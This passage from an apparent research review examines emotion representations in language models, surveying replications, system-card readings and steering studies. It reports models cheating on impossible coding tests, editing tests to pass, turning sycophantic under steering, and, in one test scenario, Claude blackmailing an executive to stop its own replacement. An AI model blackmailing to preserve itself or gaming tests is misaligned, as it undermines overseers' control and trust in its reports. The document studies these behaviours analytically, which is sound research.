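A story does not need to keep an emotion direction active all the way to the question in order to affect the answer, because a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens through attention. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at the colon, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. The result is a weighted sum of the values:

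attention output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The keys and values of the story's tokens stay available for as long as the story is in the input. Suppose that these values extend 5 units along the "afraid" direction on average, and that the values of all other tokens do not extend along it. If the question is how tense the model is, the story's tokens may match well and receive 40 percent of the attention weight, which adds 2 units of "afraid" at the colon. If the question is about groceries, the same story at the same distance from the answer may receive 2 percent, which adds 0.1 units.

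The numbers are invented, but the mechanism could explain why anxious stories raise questionnaire scores so much and have weaker or less consistent effects elsewhere. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that an assistant whose emotional tone seems consistent over a conversation may be repeatedly reactivating similar emotion concepts, without a persistent emotional state.

### Where an anxious story registers

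In an anxiety experiment, the "afraid" reading at the Assistant colon should depend on how fearful the reply will be, not on how frightened the narrator is. For example, a first-person account of an ambush might lead to a sympathetic reply with a high "loving" reading. If a multiple-choice question follows the same account, the reply might be a single letter with little emotion.

A researcher who averages the "afraid" reading over the whole prompt will probably find a large increase, but this mostly confirms that the story is frightening. The reading at the colon is more useful if the researcher compares it with the reading after a neutral control text. It is also more likely to relate to behavior. Steering along these directions changes what Claude does, and versions of a test scenario that produce higher "desperate" readings at the colon also lead to more blackmail.

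The effect of an emotional story may also depend on who tells it. Ben-Zion and colleagues put their trauma stories in the prompt, while Ho and colleagues presented the emotional scene as something the model had said. If a model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, a scene in the model's own turn should influence the tone of its next turn more easily than the same scene from a user. An experiment could test this by comparing the effects of the same story in the user's turn and in the model's.

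### The same layout in open models

Outside researchers have no access to Claude's activations, but several have repeated the extraction on open models. They mainly compare the overall layout of the 171 directions with the layout in Claude. In Claude, the first principal component explains about 27 percent of the variation among the directions and correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The second explains about 14 percent and correlates with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Both correlations are based on the 45 emotions for which human ratings were available.

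*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the original instructions and ran them through the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller assistants, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. Each model wrote one set of stories, and the researchers ran both sets through both models.

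| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | About two thirds of the way through |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 | Layer 31 of 46, fixed in advance |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | Best layer and story set |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | Best layer and story set |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the first two, because they show the highest values from dozens of layers and two sets of stories, and they use a different collection of human ratings. Even so, valence clearly appears in all four models.

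The evidence for arousal is weaker. In Gemma 2, the second component no longer matched arousal when Hollowell repeated the analysis on the 45 rated emotions alone, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated despite the correlation of 0.67. In the two small models, the correlation with arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 with stories by Apertus but rose above 0.4 with stories by Gemma. This uncertainty matters for research on anxiety because arousal separates fear from sadness.

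The models also differ in the layers where valence appears. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the main axis of the emotion directions in Apertus had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, but the correlation rose steeply after that. In Gemma 4 E4B, with the Apertus stories, the correlation peaked before the middle of the network and then dropped close to zero within a few layers. The overall arrangement of the directions changed little at that point, so the valence information was probably still there, but no longer on the main axis. A researcher who looked only about two-thirds of the way through Gemma, following the rule used for Claude, could easily miss the correlation.

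*Gemotions*, a replication on a larger model from the same family, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, instead reports valence as the main axis at all eleven layers examined. It identified this axis by the emotions at either end, such as "cheerful" and "terrified", and did not compare it with human ratings. The second axis ran from "stubborn" and "vindictive" to "serene" and "nostalgic", which does not quite match arousal.

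The same project measured average readings for emotion directions on 5,000 samples of general text and 5,000 samples from chats with language models. "Reflective", "lonely" and "desperate" had the three highest averages, in that order, in both collections. Loneliness and desperation are unlikely to dominate two such different collections. Ordinary text probably has some projection on these directions for reasons unrelated to emotion, so a "desperate" reading is hard to interpret without a baseline.

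Hollowell found that, on ordinary documents, at least 52 percent of the emotion directions peaked on a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even in documents that contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. Averages over a passage are therefore more reliable than single-token peaks. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" also had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so either one in practice measures fear in general.

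The layout also appears when models read text written by people rather than fiction written by models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* used Reddit comments that other people had labeled by emotion. The arrangement of the emotions matched human valence and arousal ratings in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B. However, the models had to name the emotion in each comment, and the analysis kept only the comments they labeled correctly, fewer than one in five. That selection probably favors clear-cut cases.

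Much of this structure may also require little processing of context. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the layout surprising and expect a simple embedding model to show something similar. Hollowell's results partly support this. In the vectors that Gemma 2 assigns to tokens before the first layer, the correlation was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Finding the layout in a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses emotion concepts as Claude does. None of these replications compared the user's message with the colon after "Assistant", so the evidence for a distinction between the user's emotion and that of the reply still comes only from Claude.

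### Readings in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, includes emotion readings for 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?" The readings were taken at the token before the reply and compared with readings on simple factual questions. In most of the Claude models tested, questions about the model's circumstances produced higher sadness readings and lower joy readings than the factual questions did, much like messages from mildly distressed users. Mythos Preview's sadness readings were clearly lower on questions about itself than on messages from distressed users.

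Anthropic also tested whether the tone of a question carries over into the reply. It rephrased 90 of the questions positively, for example by asking whether the model found anything meaningful in how its conversations begin. Just before the reply, sadness was 0.007 lower and joy 0.004 higher than with the original wording. These shifts are about a sixth and a seventh, respectively, of the differences between questions about the model and messages from distressed users. In one example that the card plots word by word, the positive wording raised valence while the model was reading the question, but the difference had disappeared by the token before the reply. Valence was slightly higher again later in the answer.

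Other changes in framing have had larger effects. In Claude Mythos 5, a later model, a preamble that introduced the questioner as part of Anthropic's model welfare team raised the readings for joy and tranquility and lowered those for sadness and fear. The preamble also included information about who was asking and why, so its emotional tone may not have caused these changes.

The most dramatic readings come when a model fails repeatedly. In one transcript, a tool that Mythos Preview needed to answer a simple question returned no output in 847 consecutive attempts. The "frustrated" direction peaked early, "desperate" rose gradually as the model tried stranger workarounds, and "sorry" rose at the end as it redrafted an apology. In another transcript, "desperate" rose while the model repeatedly failed to prove an inequality that cannot be proved, then dropped when it settled for a trivial special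 case.

These long stretches of high readings are consistent with the finding that emotion readings follow the current text. Each failed command was a new reason for a high reading, and the model's own words added emotional text to the input, including a code comment that read "This is getting desperate". An anxiety induction would need the reading to stay high after the story has ended and the subject has changed. The closest evidence on that point comes from "answer thrashing", a rare fault in which the model repeatedly tries to write one word and produces another. In Anthropic's average over 40 cases, the readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first error, stayed high while the errors continued, and returned to baseline once the model recovered.

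## Studies that measure activations and behavior under the same emotional prompts

Emotion readings from a model's activations can explain its behavior only if the two change together, but most researchers record only one of them. A few studies have measured both under the same prompts, and two small ones from 2026 each found a mismatch. In one, the prompt that produced the most shortcut language changed the activations least. In the other, two messages had similar effects on emotion readings but different effects on behavior.

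### Gradients, decoded strings and a stress score

Li and colleagues made an early attempt in their 2023 study of emotional appeals. They asked Flan-T5-Large to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with and without each appeal, and calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the output:

contribution of a word = ‖gradient of the output with respect to the word's vector‖

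The gradient describes how the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly, and it is longer when the output is more sensitive to that word. Words in the original instruction contributed more when certain appeals followed them. Positive words such as "success" and "confidence" contributed more than half of the total on four of eight tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that the appeals enrich the model's representation of the instruction.

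The length of a gradient has no sign, however, so a word that distracts the model can have as long a gradient as one that helps it. Flan-T5-Large was also an unfortunate choice for explaining why the appeals improve performance, since it gained less from them than any of the other five models. On Instruction Induction with human-written prompts, the best appeal raised its score by only 0.28 points, and the average appeal lowered it by 2.3.

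In *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, Li and colleagues used a different method, EmotionDecode. They averaged the vectors that Llama 2 13B computes for their encouraging prompts and converted the average back into text at several late layers. The results were strings of word fragments such as "llamadoagneVerprisefuncRORaggi", which they appended to ordinary task prompts. With the string from the last layer, Llama 2 scored at least as well as with the original prompt on all seven tasks. With the same string, GPT-4 improved on three tasks, stayed the same on three and did worse on one.

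As one possible explanation, the researchers compare these strings to dopamine and suggest that they come from a "reward area" in the model. But they define this area as the one that contains all prompts that improve performance, so saying that a string comes from it only restates that the string helped. If unreadable fragments do improve GPT-4's answers, emotional meaning is not the obvious reason. The study includes strings decoded from neutral text as a control, but they are hard to compare with the encouraging strings because the two sets of results must use different scales. GPT-4's scores on the unchanged prompts lie between 0.05 and 0.10 in the results for encouraging strings and between 0.93 and 1 in those for neutral strings.

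Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring an emotion-like quantity in *StressPrompt*. They wrote 100 prompts describing situations of varying stress, and 20 people rated the stress of each from 1 to 10. Seven open models then took standard benchmarks with these prompts as their standing instructions. The paper reports that performance usually peaked at moderate stress, as it does in people according to the Yerkes-Dodson law.

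The size of this effect differed much between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 8B scored 27.5 percent at stress level 1, 56.0 at level 5 and 53.0 at level 10, while Phi-3-mini stayed between 69.8 and 70.1 throughout. Llama 3's score with the least stressful prompts was barely above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. A loss this large looks more like trouble with the test format than a lack of motivation.

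Shen and colleagues recorded activations on the stress prompts, took the first principal component as a "stress vector" and used the projection onto it as a stress score. Activations at the last token of the prompt separated low-stress from high-stress prompts in the deeper layers of Llama 3 but not in the early layers. However, the first principal component is only the direction along which activations varied most across the 100 prompts. The score may reflect topic and vocabulary as much as stress, because prompts about deadlines and prompts about rest differ in those too.

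They did not test whether the stress score predicts performance. A good test would compare prompts that people had rated as equally stressful. If the prompts with higher internal scores also led to better or worse answers, the score would contain information that the human ratings do not.

### Eight framings of an impossible task

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) compared activations and behavior more directly. The study used four programming tasks that no code can solve as stated, such as summing a list of any length in constant time without loops or the built-in sum function. Each conversation began with the task and some visible tests. A second message reported the result of the first attempt and framed the next one in one of eight ways, and a short closing message followed. Qwen 3.5 0.8B completed five runs for each combination of task and framing, for a total of 160 conversations.

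A program searched the final responses for words that suggest a shortcut, such as "hardcod" and "visible tests", and for words that suggest honesty about the problem, such as "impossible" and "cannot". It also ran the code on hidden tests. For the activations, Usman averaged the vectors at the last token of the response and measured how far each framing was from CALM:

activation shift = ‖(mean *h* under the framing) − (mean *h* under CALM)‖

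The shifts below come from the last layer, where they were largest. The other columns give the number of runs out of 20.

| Framing | Activation shift | Shortcut words | Honesty words | Passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URGENCY | 41.01 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| APPROVAL | 39.24 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| CURIOSITY | 34.84 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| THREAT | 27.77 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| ENCOURAGEMENT | 24.64 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
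| SHAME | 24.27 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| PRESSURE | 24.13 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| CALM | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

PRESSURE led to shortcut words in 11 runs but had the smallest activation shift of the seven other framings. URGENCY had the largest shift but led to shortcut words in only 3 runs. Usman concludes that the size of an activation change does not reliably predict its effect on behavior.

The wording of the framings could explain the 11 runs more simply. The PRESSURE message includes the sentence "A narrow shortcut is acceptable if it gets the visible checks green." URGENCY describes a system failure and asks for something that works on the visible inputs, but does not explicitly approve a shortcut. A model that follows instructions would therefore take more shortcuts under PRESSURE, whatever the emotional tone. Usman similarly concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than stress.

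The scoring makes the problem worse because "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" are both on the list of shortcut words, and PRESSURE is the only framing that contains either phrase. A response would count as a shortcut just for repeating the user's words. The honesty scores have the same weakness. The two framings that scored highest for honesty, CALM and CURIOSITY, both contain "cannot" and "general case", which are on the honesty list.

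Repetition is less likely to explain the results from running the code. In three PRESSURE runs, the code passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, as would be expected if it were written only for the visible cases. This also happened in one APPROVAL run, but in no runs in the other conditions. If three such failures were distributed at random among the 40 PRESSURE and CALM runs, all three would fall under PRESSURE about 12 percent of the time.

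The framings that appear to change behavior also differ when behavior is measured by the hidden tests. Because the tasks are impossible, code that passes every hidden test has almost certainly broken one of the stated rules. By this measure, APPROVAL, THREAT and URGENCY led to more rule-breaking than PRESSURE. The mismatch between activations and behavior therefore depends partly on which outcome is measured, although CURIOSITY still produced a large activation shift and no passes.

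### Activations from the end of a response

An activation measured at the last token of a response cannot explain that response, because the model has already written its code and explanation, and the activation reflects both. If URGENCY leads to a different kind of answer than CALM, the activations at the end will differ even if nothing resembling urgency influenced the writing. An activation measured just before the response would not have this problem.

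The last layer adds to the difficulty because it mainly serves to predict the next token. Usman found shifts below 2.5 in all the earlier layers and above 24 in the last one. Responses had a limit of 220 tokens, so some may have stopped partway through a line of code while others ended normally. These differences would affect the prediction of the next token and could account for part of the shift.

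The shifts may not be stable enough to rank the framings either. Usman gives two figures for the shift between PRESSURE and CALM in the same model, 24.13 and 34.24, the second apparently from a separate run of those two framings. With the second figure, PRESSURE would have the fourth-largest shift, almost level with CURIOSITY. Comparing two samples of responses to the same framing would show how much of each shift is due to chance.

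Usman also steered two Qwen models with the PRESSURE-minus-CALM direction, changing activations at the last layer as the models answered four questions in which option B was the shortcut. In the 2B model, adding the direction raised the average probability of B from 51.8 to 58.7 percent, and steering toward CALM lowered it to 44.8 percent. The effects were reversed in the smaller model, where adding the direction lowered the probability from 15.8 to 11.8 percent and steering toward CALM raised it to 27.2 percent.

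Four questions are too few to show that the direction works only in the larger model. Steering at the last layer also acts almost directly on the probabilities of the letters, because no later layers process the change. It could raise or lower the probability of "B" without affecting anything that resembles a decision about shortcuts. Switching which letter stands for the shortcut would test this.

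### Directions from the prompts and directions from other text

Usman derives the directions from the framings under study. Activations for PRESSURE responses will therefore lie further along the PRESSURE-minus-CALM direction, on average, than those for CALM responses. This would also be true if the two messages differed only in an instruction. A direction derived from separate text about an emotion allows a real test, because the framing might not move the activations along it.

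Suppose an activation has two entries, one for fear and one for permission to cut corners, and CALM is at (0, 0). PRESSURE moves the activation to (1, 5) and URGENCY moves it to (6, 1), so the shifts are 5.1 and 6.1 long. If the model takes shortcuts in proportion to the second entry, PRESSURE leads to five times as many shortcuts as URGENCY, despite its smaller shift. The PRESSURE-minus-CALM direction mostly reflects permission, whatever a researcher calls it. A fear direction derived from other text would be (1, 0), and projecting the shifts onto it would give 1 for PRESSURE and 6 for URGENCY.

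In Usman's study, the first principal component of the seven framing directions explains 59.5 percent of their variation and has a cosine similarity of 0.951 with a contrast between positive and negative framings. But the two positive framings, CURIOSITY and ENCOURAGEMENT, encourage the model to explain the impossibility or to be honest, while PRESSURE and THREAT draw its attention to the visible tests. The component could equally well represent this difference in what the user wants or the difference in valence. Usman describes the analysis as exploratory and does not claim that the directions represent emotions.

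Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, avoided both the late reading and the circular direction in a study of cheating on programming tasks. They had models write stories in which 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data, went well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call "task badness". To check it, they told the models that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. The reading along this direction rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds.

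They then took readings from Qwen3.6-27B during tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before the model first edited a test, the average reading rose from 3.8 to 6.1 percent of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points over the matching turns. The increase came before the cheating, so the cheating cannot have caused it.

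The reading still did not determine what the model would do. In 73 percent of the runs without cheating, it at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, runs that failed honestly had readings as high as runs that cheated. The task-badness direction is also only partly emotional, since 34 percent of its squared length lies within the space of 53 emotion directions. Repeated failure raised the reading in these experiments, so the study does not show what an emotional prompt would do. Its method would work for Usman's framings if fear or desperation were measured instead of task badness.

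### Emotional rewrites of arithmetic problems

*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) reports that larger activation shifts go with worse performance. The researchers trained a model to rewrite 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional tones without changing any quantity. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and east for 8 hours at 18 miles per hour, which leaves him 54 miles from home, the correct answer. When the problem described "revolting" hours and a "pathetic" speed, Qwen 2.5 3B answered 234 miles, the total distance driven.

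Across eighteen models, the emotional versions typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, while unemotional paraphrases of similar length caused no consistent drop. The short emotional sentences that Zhao and colleagues put before their questions had a smaller effect. One likely reason for the difference is that a rewrite spreads emotional words through the problem itself, where they are harder to ignore.

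For four open models, Dokme and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations over each version of a problem and measured the distance from the original as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Emotional versions were three to four times as far from the original as versions converted back to a neutral tone. Disgust and fear shifted the activations most and also reduced accuracy most, by an average of 6.4 and 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 points for joy.

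These readings come from the problem rather than the finished answer, which avoids the timing issue in Usman's study. The six versions also ask for the same thing, while Usman's framings give different instructions. That may be why distance predicts behavior better here.

But the distance between activations does not show what has changed. A rewrite full of words such as "nauseating" and "filthy" changes the activations for many reasons. Dokme and colleagues' classifier recognized emotional versions almost perfectly, but it may have relied on vocabulary. Their rewrites with disgusting content but no emotion words also lowered the models' accuracy on the problems, by about 3.5 points. Vivid content that distracts the model from the numbers could therefore explain both the activation shifts and the errors. Measuring the same texts' activations along a separately obtained disgust direction would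 be more informative, particularly if the measurements predicted which problems a model got wrong.

### A supportive message after repeated failure

Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, used probes trained on separate text. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks that required a command-line tool that always returned an error. Once the model had tried at least five times and had become unusually uncertain about its next token, they inserted a message in the user's turn. They ran each task once with each of five messages and once with no message, for 300 episodes in total.

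The supportive first-person message told the model that the failure was not its fault and added, "You can stop if you want, or try something different." The impersonal version made the same points in the form of a system notice, with the line "The option to stop is available." Two technical messages, one impersonal and one in the first person, mentioned a possible permissions problem and suggested another approach. The fifth message was the supportive first-person message with its words in random order.

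The table shows how often the model abandoned the task, how strongly its next tokens attended to the message, and the average scores on two of the eight emotion probes over the ten steps after the message.

| Message | Attempts | Abandoned | Attention | "Desperate" | "Resigned" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 8% | – | – | – |
| Technical, impersonal | 33.4 | 8% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Technical, first person | 32.7 | 12% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
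| Supportive, impersonal | 31.0 | 14% | 0.47 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Supportive, first person | 26.7 | 36% | 0.43 | −0.08 | 1.20 |
| Supportive, first person, scrambled | 33.3 | 8% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The scrambled message has the same words and length as the supportive one, and the model attended to it most, but the abandonment rate stayed at 8 percent. Unusual words or attention alone therefore cannot explain the 36 percent. The probe scores after the scrambled message also stayed close to those after the technical messages, so a few emotional words were not enough to change them.

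However, scrambling removes both the reassurance and the permission to stop. Switching to a technical message does too, since neither technical message includes the option of stopping. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model gave up because it was comforted or because it was told it could stop. Testing one message that only gives permission and another that only offers comfort would separate the two explanations. The model's final messages after the supportive first-person text, such as "I understand I'll stop trying to use the bash tool", fit the permission explanation.

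Permission may also explain the gap between the two supportive messages. Santana and Vico suggest that the model responds to the presence of someone addressing it, but they acknowledge that "You can stop if you want" is more direct than "The option to stop is available". They also conclude that the effect requires both supportive content and the first person. If the two effects only added up, we would expect an abandonment rate of 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 percent, half the observed rate. But their test for a combined effect beyond the sum was not significant for abandonment (p = .107) and only just significant for the number of attempts (p = .046).

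### How similar were the emotion readings?

Each probe scores an activation *h* as *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* is a direction and *b* is a constant. Santana and Vico trained the probes on 10,000 short stories about eight emotions, and the probes identified the emotion in held-out stories with 99.3 percent accuracy. They report that the impersonal supportive message changed the scores of seven of the eight probes in much the same way as the first-person one, but led to far less abandonment.

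The probes' accuracy on stories may not carry over to coding sessions, where most of the text is commands and error messages. Hollowell found that, in ordinary text, eight of ten story-based directions in the fear family in Gemma 2 had their highest reading on the same token, a numeral in one chat transcript. The absolute scores in the broken-tool experiment are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from an uneventful coding session.

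Differences between messages are more trustworthy because the tasks and the tool were the same. But the scores are averaged over the ten steps after the message, and in some episodes the model may have written during those steps that it was giving up. The probes would then pick up the tone of that text, which is a result of the decision to give up. Scores from the first token after the message, before the model had written anything, would rule this out.

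Compared with the impersonal technical message, the two supportive messages raised the "resigned" score by similar amounts, 0.57 for the first-person version and 0.61 for the impersonal one. They differed more on the "desperate" score, which fell by 0.48 after the first-person message but by only 0.23 after the impersonal supportive message. If desperation keeps the model trying, this difference could account for part of the gap in abandonment. In a figure caption, Santana and Vico say the impersonal supportive message moved the probes only part of the way toward the first-person message on most emotions.

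### What the two mismatches leave possible

Usman measured how far activations moved in any direction, so that mismatch counts only against using total movement as a measure of emotional effect. A framing could still cause the shortcuts by moving activations along one particular direction, even if it moved them little overall. Santana and Vico's result is more relevant because they measured named emotion directions. It counts against the idea that these eight scores alone determine whether the model gives up. But they took the scores from one layer near the end of the network, and the relevant information could lie in an earlier layer or along a direction they did not measure.

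In both experiments, the prompt with the strongest effect on behavior also gave the most direct permission for that behavior. Instruction-following is therefore the main alternative to an emotional explanation, but the two could also work together. For example, Qwen might give up only when its reading on the "resigned" direction is high and the user has plainly said that it may stop. The first-person message meets both conditions, while the impersonal one meets only the first. A high reading would then be necessary for the effect but not sufficient.

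Another possible account is that only the plain permission matters and the "resigned" reading rises as a by-product of supportive text. This account predicts roughly the same abandonment rates in all six conditions. If a researcher held the "resigned" reading at its usual level after the first-person message, abandonment would fall back to about 8 percent under the first account but stay at 36 percent under the second.

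## What happens when emotion directions are changed directly

In a steering experiment, researchers change a model's activations along an emotion direction and keep the prompt the same, so any change in behavior must come from the intervention. Sofroniew and colleagues found large effects on preferences, blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results in smaller open models have been less consistent.

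Sofroniew's team first checked that the directions have roughly the effects their names suggest. They gave Claude the question "How does he feel?" and started the answer with "He feels". Steering at a strength of 0.5 (half the average activation length) reliably made the matching emotion word more likely. Steering changed Claude's written answers less when the question was about its own feelings. With "desperate" at 0.5, Claude described itself as "functional and responsive right now", so even very strong steering may not show up in a self-report.

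### Preferences between activities

The preference experiment used 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose one activity from every possible pair, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a player who leads by 212 points wins about 77 percent of the time.

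Emotion readings on the words describing an activity predicted its rating, with a correlation of 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To test whether the directions also influence choices, the researchers steered along them on the words for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. At a strength of 0.5, "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 directions tested, those whose readings had better predicted preferences also shifted preferences more when used for steering (r = 0.85).

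However, a steering strength of 0.5 is far larger than any reading the activities produce by themselves. The "blissful" readings ranged from −0.019, for giving instructions for a mass casualty attack, to 0.038, for brainstorming wild ideas. If these readings are cosine similarities, like many others in the study, they can be compared directly with steering strengths, because both are fractions of an activation's length. In that case, steering moved the activations almost nine times as far as the gap of 0.057 between these two activities.

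A rough calculation suggests that the direction explains little of Claude's ordinary preferences. If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, a gap of 0.057 is worth

212 × 0.057 / 0.5 = 24 Elo points

The two activities are 1,502 points apart. Small changes may have a more than proportional effect, and several emotion directions could act together. Still, most of the correlation probably has another cause. For example, training Claude to refuse harmful requests could lower both an attack's rating and its "blissful" reading.

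Strong steering can also distort how the model interprets an activity. When steered toward "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212-point increase may therefore reflect misinterpreted activities rather than a stronger preference for them.

Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although readings predicted preferences about equally well throughout the network. A late-layer reading can therefore predict behavior well even though steering at that layer has almost no effect.

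### Blackmail and impossible code

In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Alex could threaten to reveal the affair unless Johnson stops the replacement. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognized the test so well that it never blackmailed anyone.

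The coding experiment used seven tasks with tests that no legitimate solution can pass. One requires a function that sums 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The numbers in the tests are evenly spaced, so a formula can give their sum almost instantly. In one transcript, Claude wrote code that applied the formula after checking only ten of the numbers for even spacing, so the code would give wrong totals for many other lists.

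The table shows the results for one blackmail scenario and the summing task.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent as the strength of the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Increasing "calm" over the same range lowered the rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent. These strengths are at most a fifth of those in the preference experiment.

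The summing transcript with "desperate" at +0.05 contains no visible sign of emotion. Claude notes that the last test is too slow, looks at the test inputs and proposes the formula. The cheating therefore cannot be a reaction to Claude's own emotional text, unlike the frustration of Gemma, which read its own frustrated replies and continued in the same tone. Reducing "calm" to −0.05 left more traces of emotion, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The "desperate" transcript is a single example, though, and visible signs of emotion generally became more common as steering got stronger.

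### Pleasant and unpleasant emotions

Steering Claude toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, while steering it away from "nervous" increased blackmail, so unpleasant emotions did not simply make Claude behave worse. When steered away from "nervous", Claude was confident and had few moral reservations, whereas the unsteered model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead.

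These results fit how people tend to act under each emotion better than they fit how pleasant the emotion is. People tend to look for any way out when desperate and to hesitate when nervous. An anxious story could plausibly increase activation along both the desperate and nervous directions, and their effects on blackmail would then partly cancel.

Blackmail peaked with "angry" at a strength of about +0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At +0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage, which does not count as blackmail. Claude often did the same with "calm" at −0.1. The blackmail rate fell in these cases because Claude did a different kind of harm, so someone who saw only that rate would wrongly conclude that extreme anger is safer than mild anger.

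The directions for deflected anger are active when the context implies anger but the speaker does not show it. In one transcript, one of these directions was active while Claude drafted its blackmail email in polite, professional language. But steering with them had little or no effect on the blackmail rate, so a direction can be active during a behavior without contributing much to it.

Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic in ordinary conversation, so "calm" has a drawback even though it looks like a safe choice in the blackmail and coding experiments. Steering away from these emotions made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user says that their paintings predict future events and that they are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggests coincidence and proposes a test. With "loving" at +0.1, it tells the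 user not to fear their "gift". With "calm" at −0.1, it swears at the user and demands that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

Steering along the separate directions for the other speaker's emotions had different effects from steering along the ordinary ones. After the message "Hi, Claude", the ordinary "afraid" direction made Claude plead for help, while the "other speaker is afraid" direction made it offer reassurance. If a frightened user mainly activates the second kind of direction, experiments with the first kind are weak evidence of how that user's message affects Claude. Many of the replies were barely coherent at these steering strengths, so they only illustrate the difference.

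### Valence, arousal and dominance in Qwen3-8B

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered an open model along broad dimensions of emotion instead of named emotions. Their method, E-STEER, uses valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Each ranges from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral.

E-STEER relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two parts. Its encoder rewrites an activation *h* as a list of features *z*, most of which are zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation. To find the features for valence, the researchers compared prompts that set the same task but assigned different emotions, and kept the features that changed most and most consistently. They did the same for arousal and dominance. To steer, they calculate how the decoder's output changes when the features for one dimension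 move by an amount δ along a unit vector *u*:

*d* = decoder(*z* + δ*u*) − decoder(*z*)

They then scale the result to the length of the current activation, and add the three dimensions together:

*d*(scaled) = (*d* / ‖*d*‖) × ‖*h*‖ × δ / δ(max)

*h*(new) = *h* + α × [*d*(valence) + *d*(arousal) + *d*(dominance)], using the scaled vectors

If α is 1 and δ(max) is 10, a setting of +3 adds a vector 30 percent as long as the activation. With a linear decoder, however, the printed formula would push the model in the same direction at −3 and +3, because a negative δ reverses *d* and the factor δ / δ(max) reverses it again. The reported results differ between the two settings, so the experiments must have handled the sign differently from the printed formula.

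Sun and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B at its 17th layer. The table shows the relative change from neutral at the best setting for each dimension.

| Outcome | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on logic, coding and mathematics | +3.4% (neutral to positive) | +4.7% (at +3) | up to +14.5% (depends on difficulty) |
| Probability of unsafe output | −52.7% (at −3) | −21.7% (at −3) | −68.3% (at +6) |
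| Success as a multi-step agent | +16.0% (at −3) | +16.7% (at +3) | +28.0% (at +3) |

The accuracy gains are small in absolute terms. When the logic test was repeated with random sampling, accuracy rose from 57.5 percent at neutral valence to 60.7 percent at +3. Choosing the best of several settings also favors settings that scored well by chance, just as reporting the best of eleven emotional sentences favors sentences that did.

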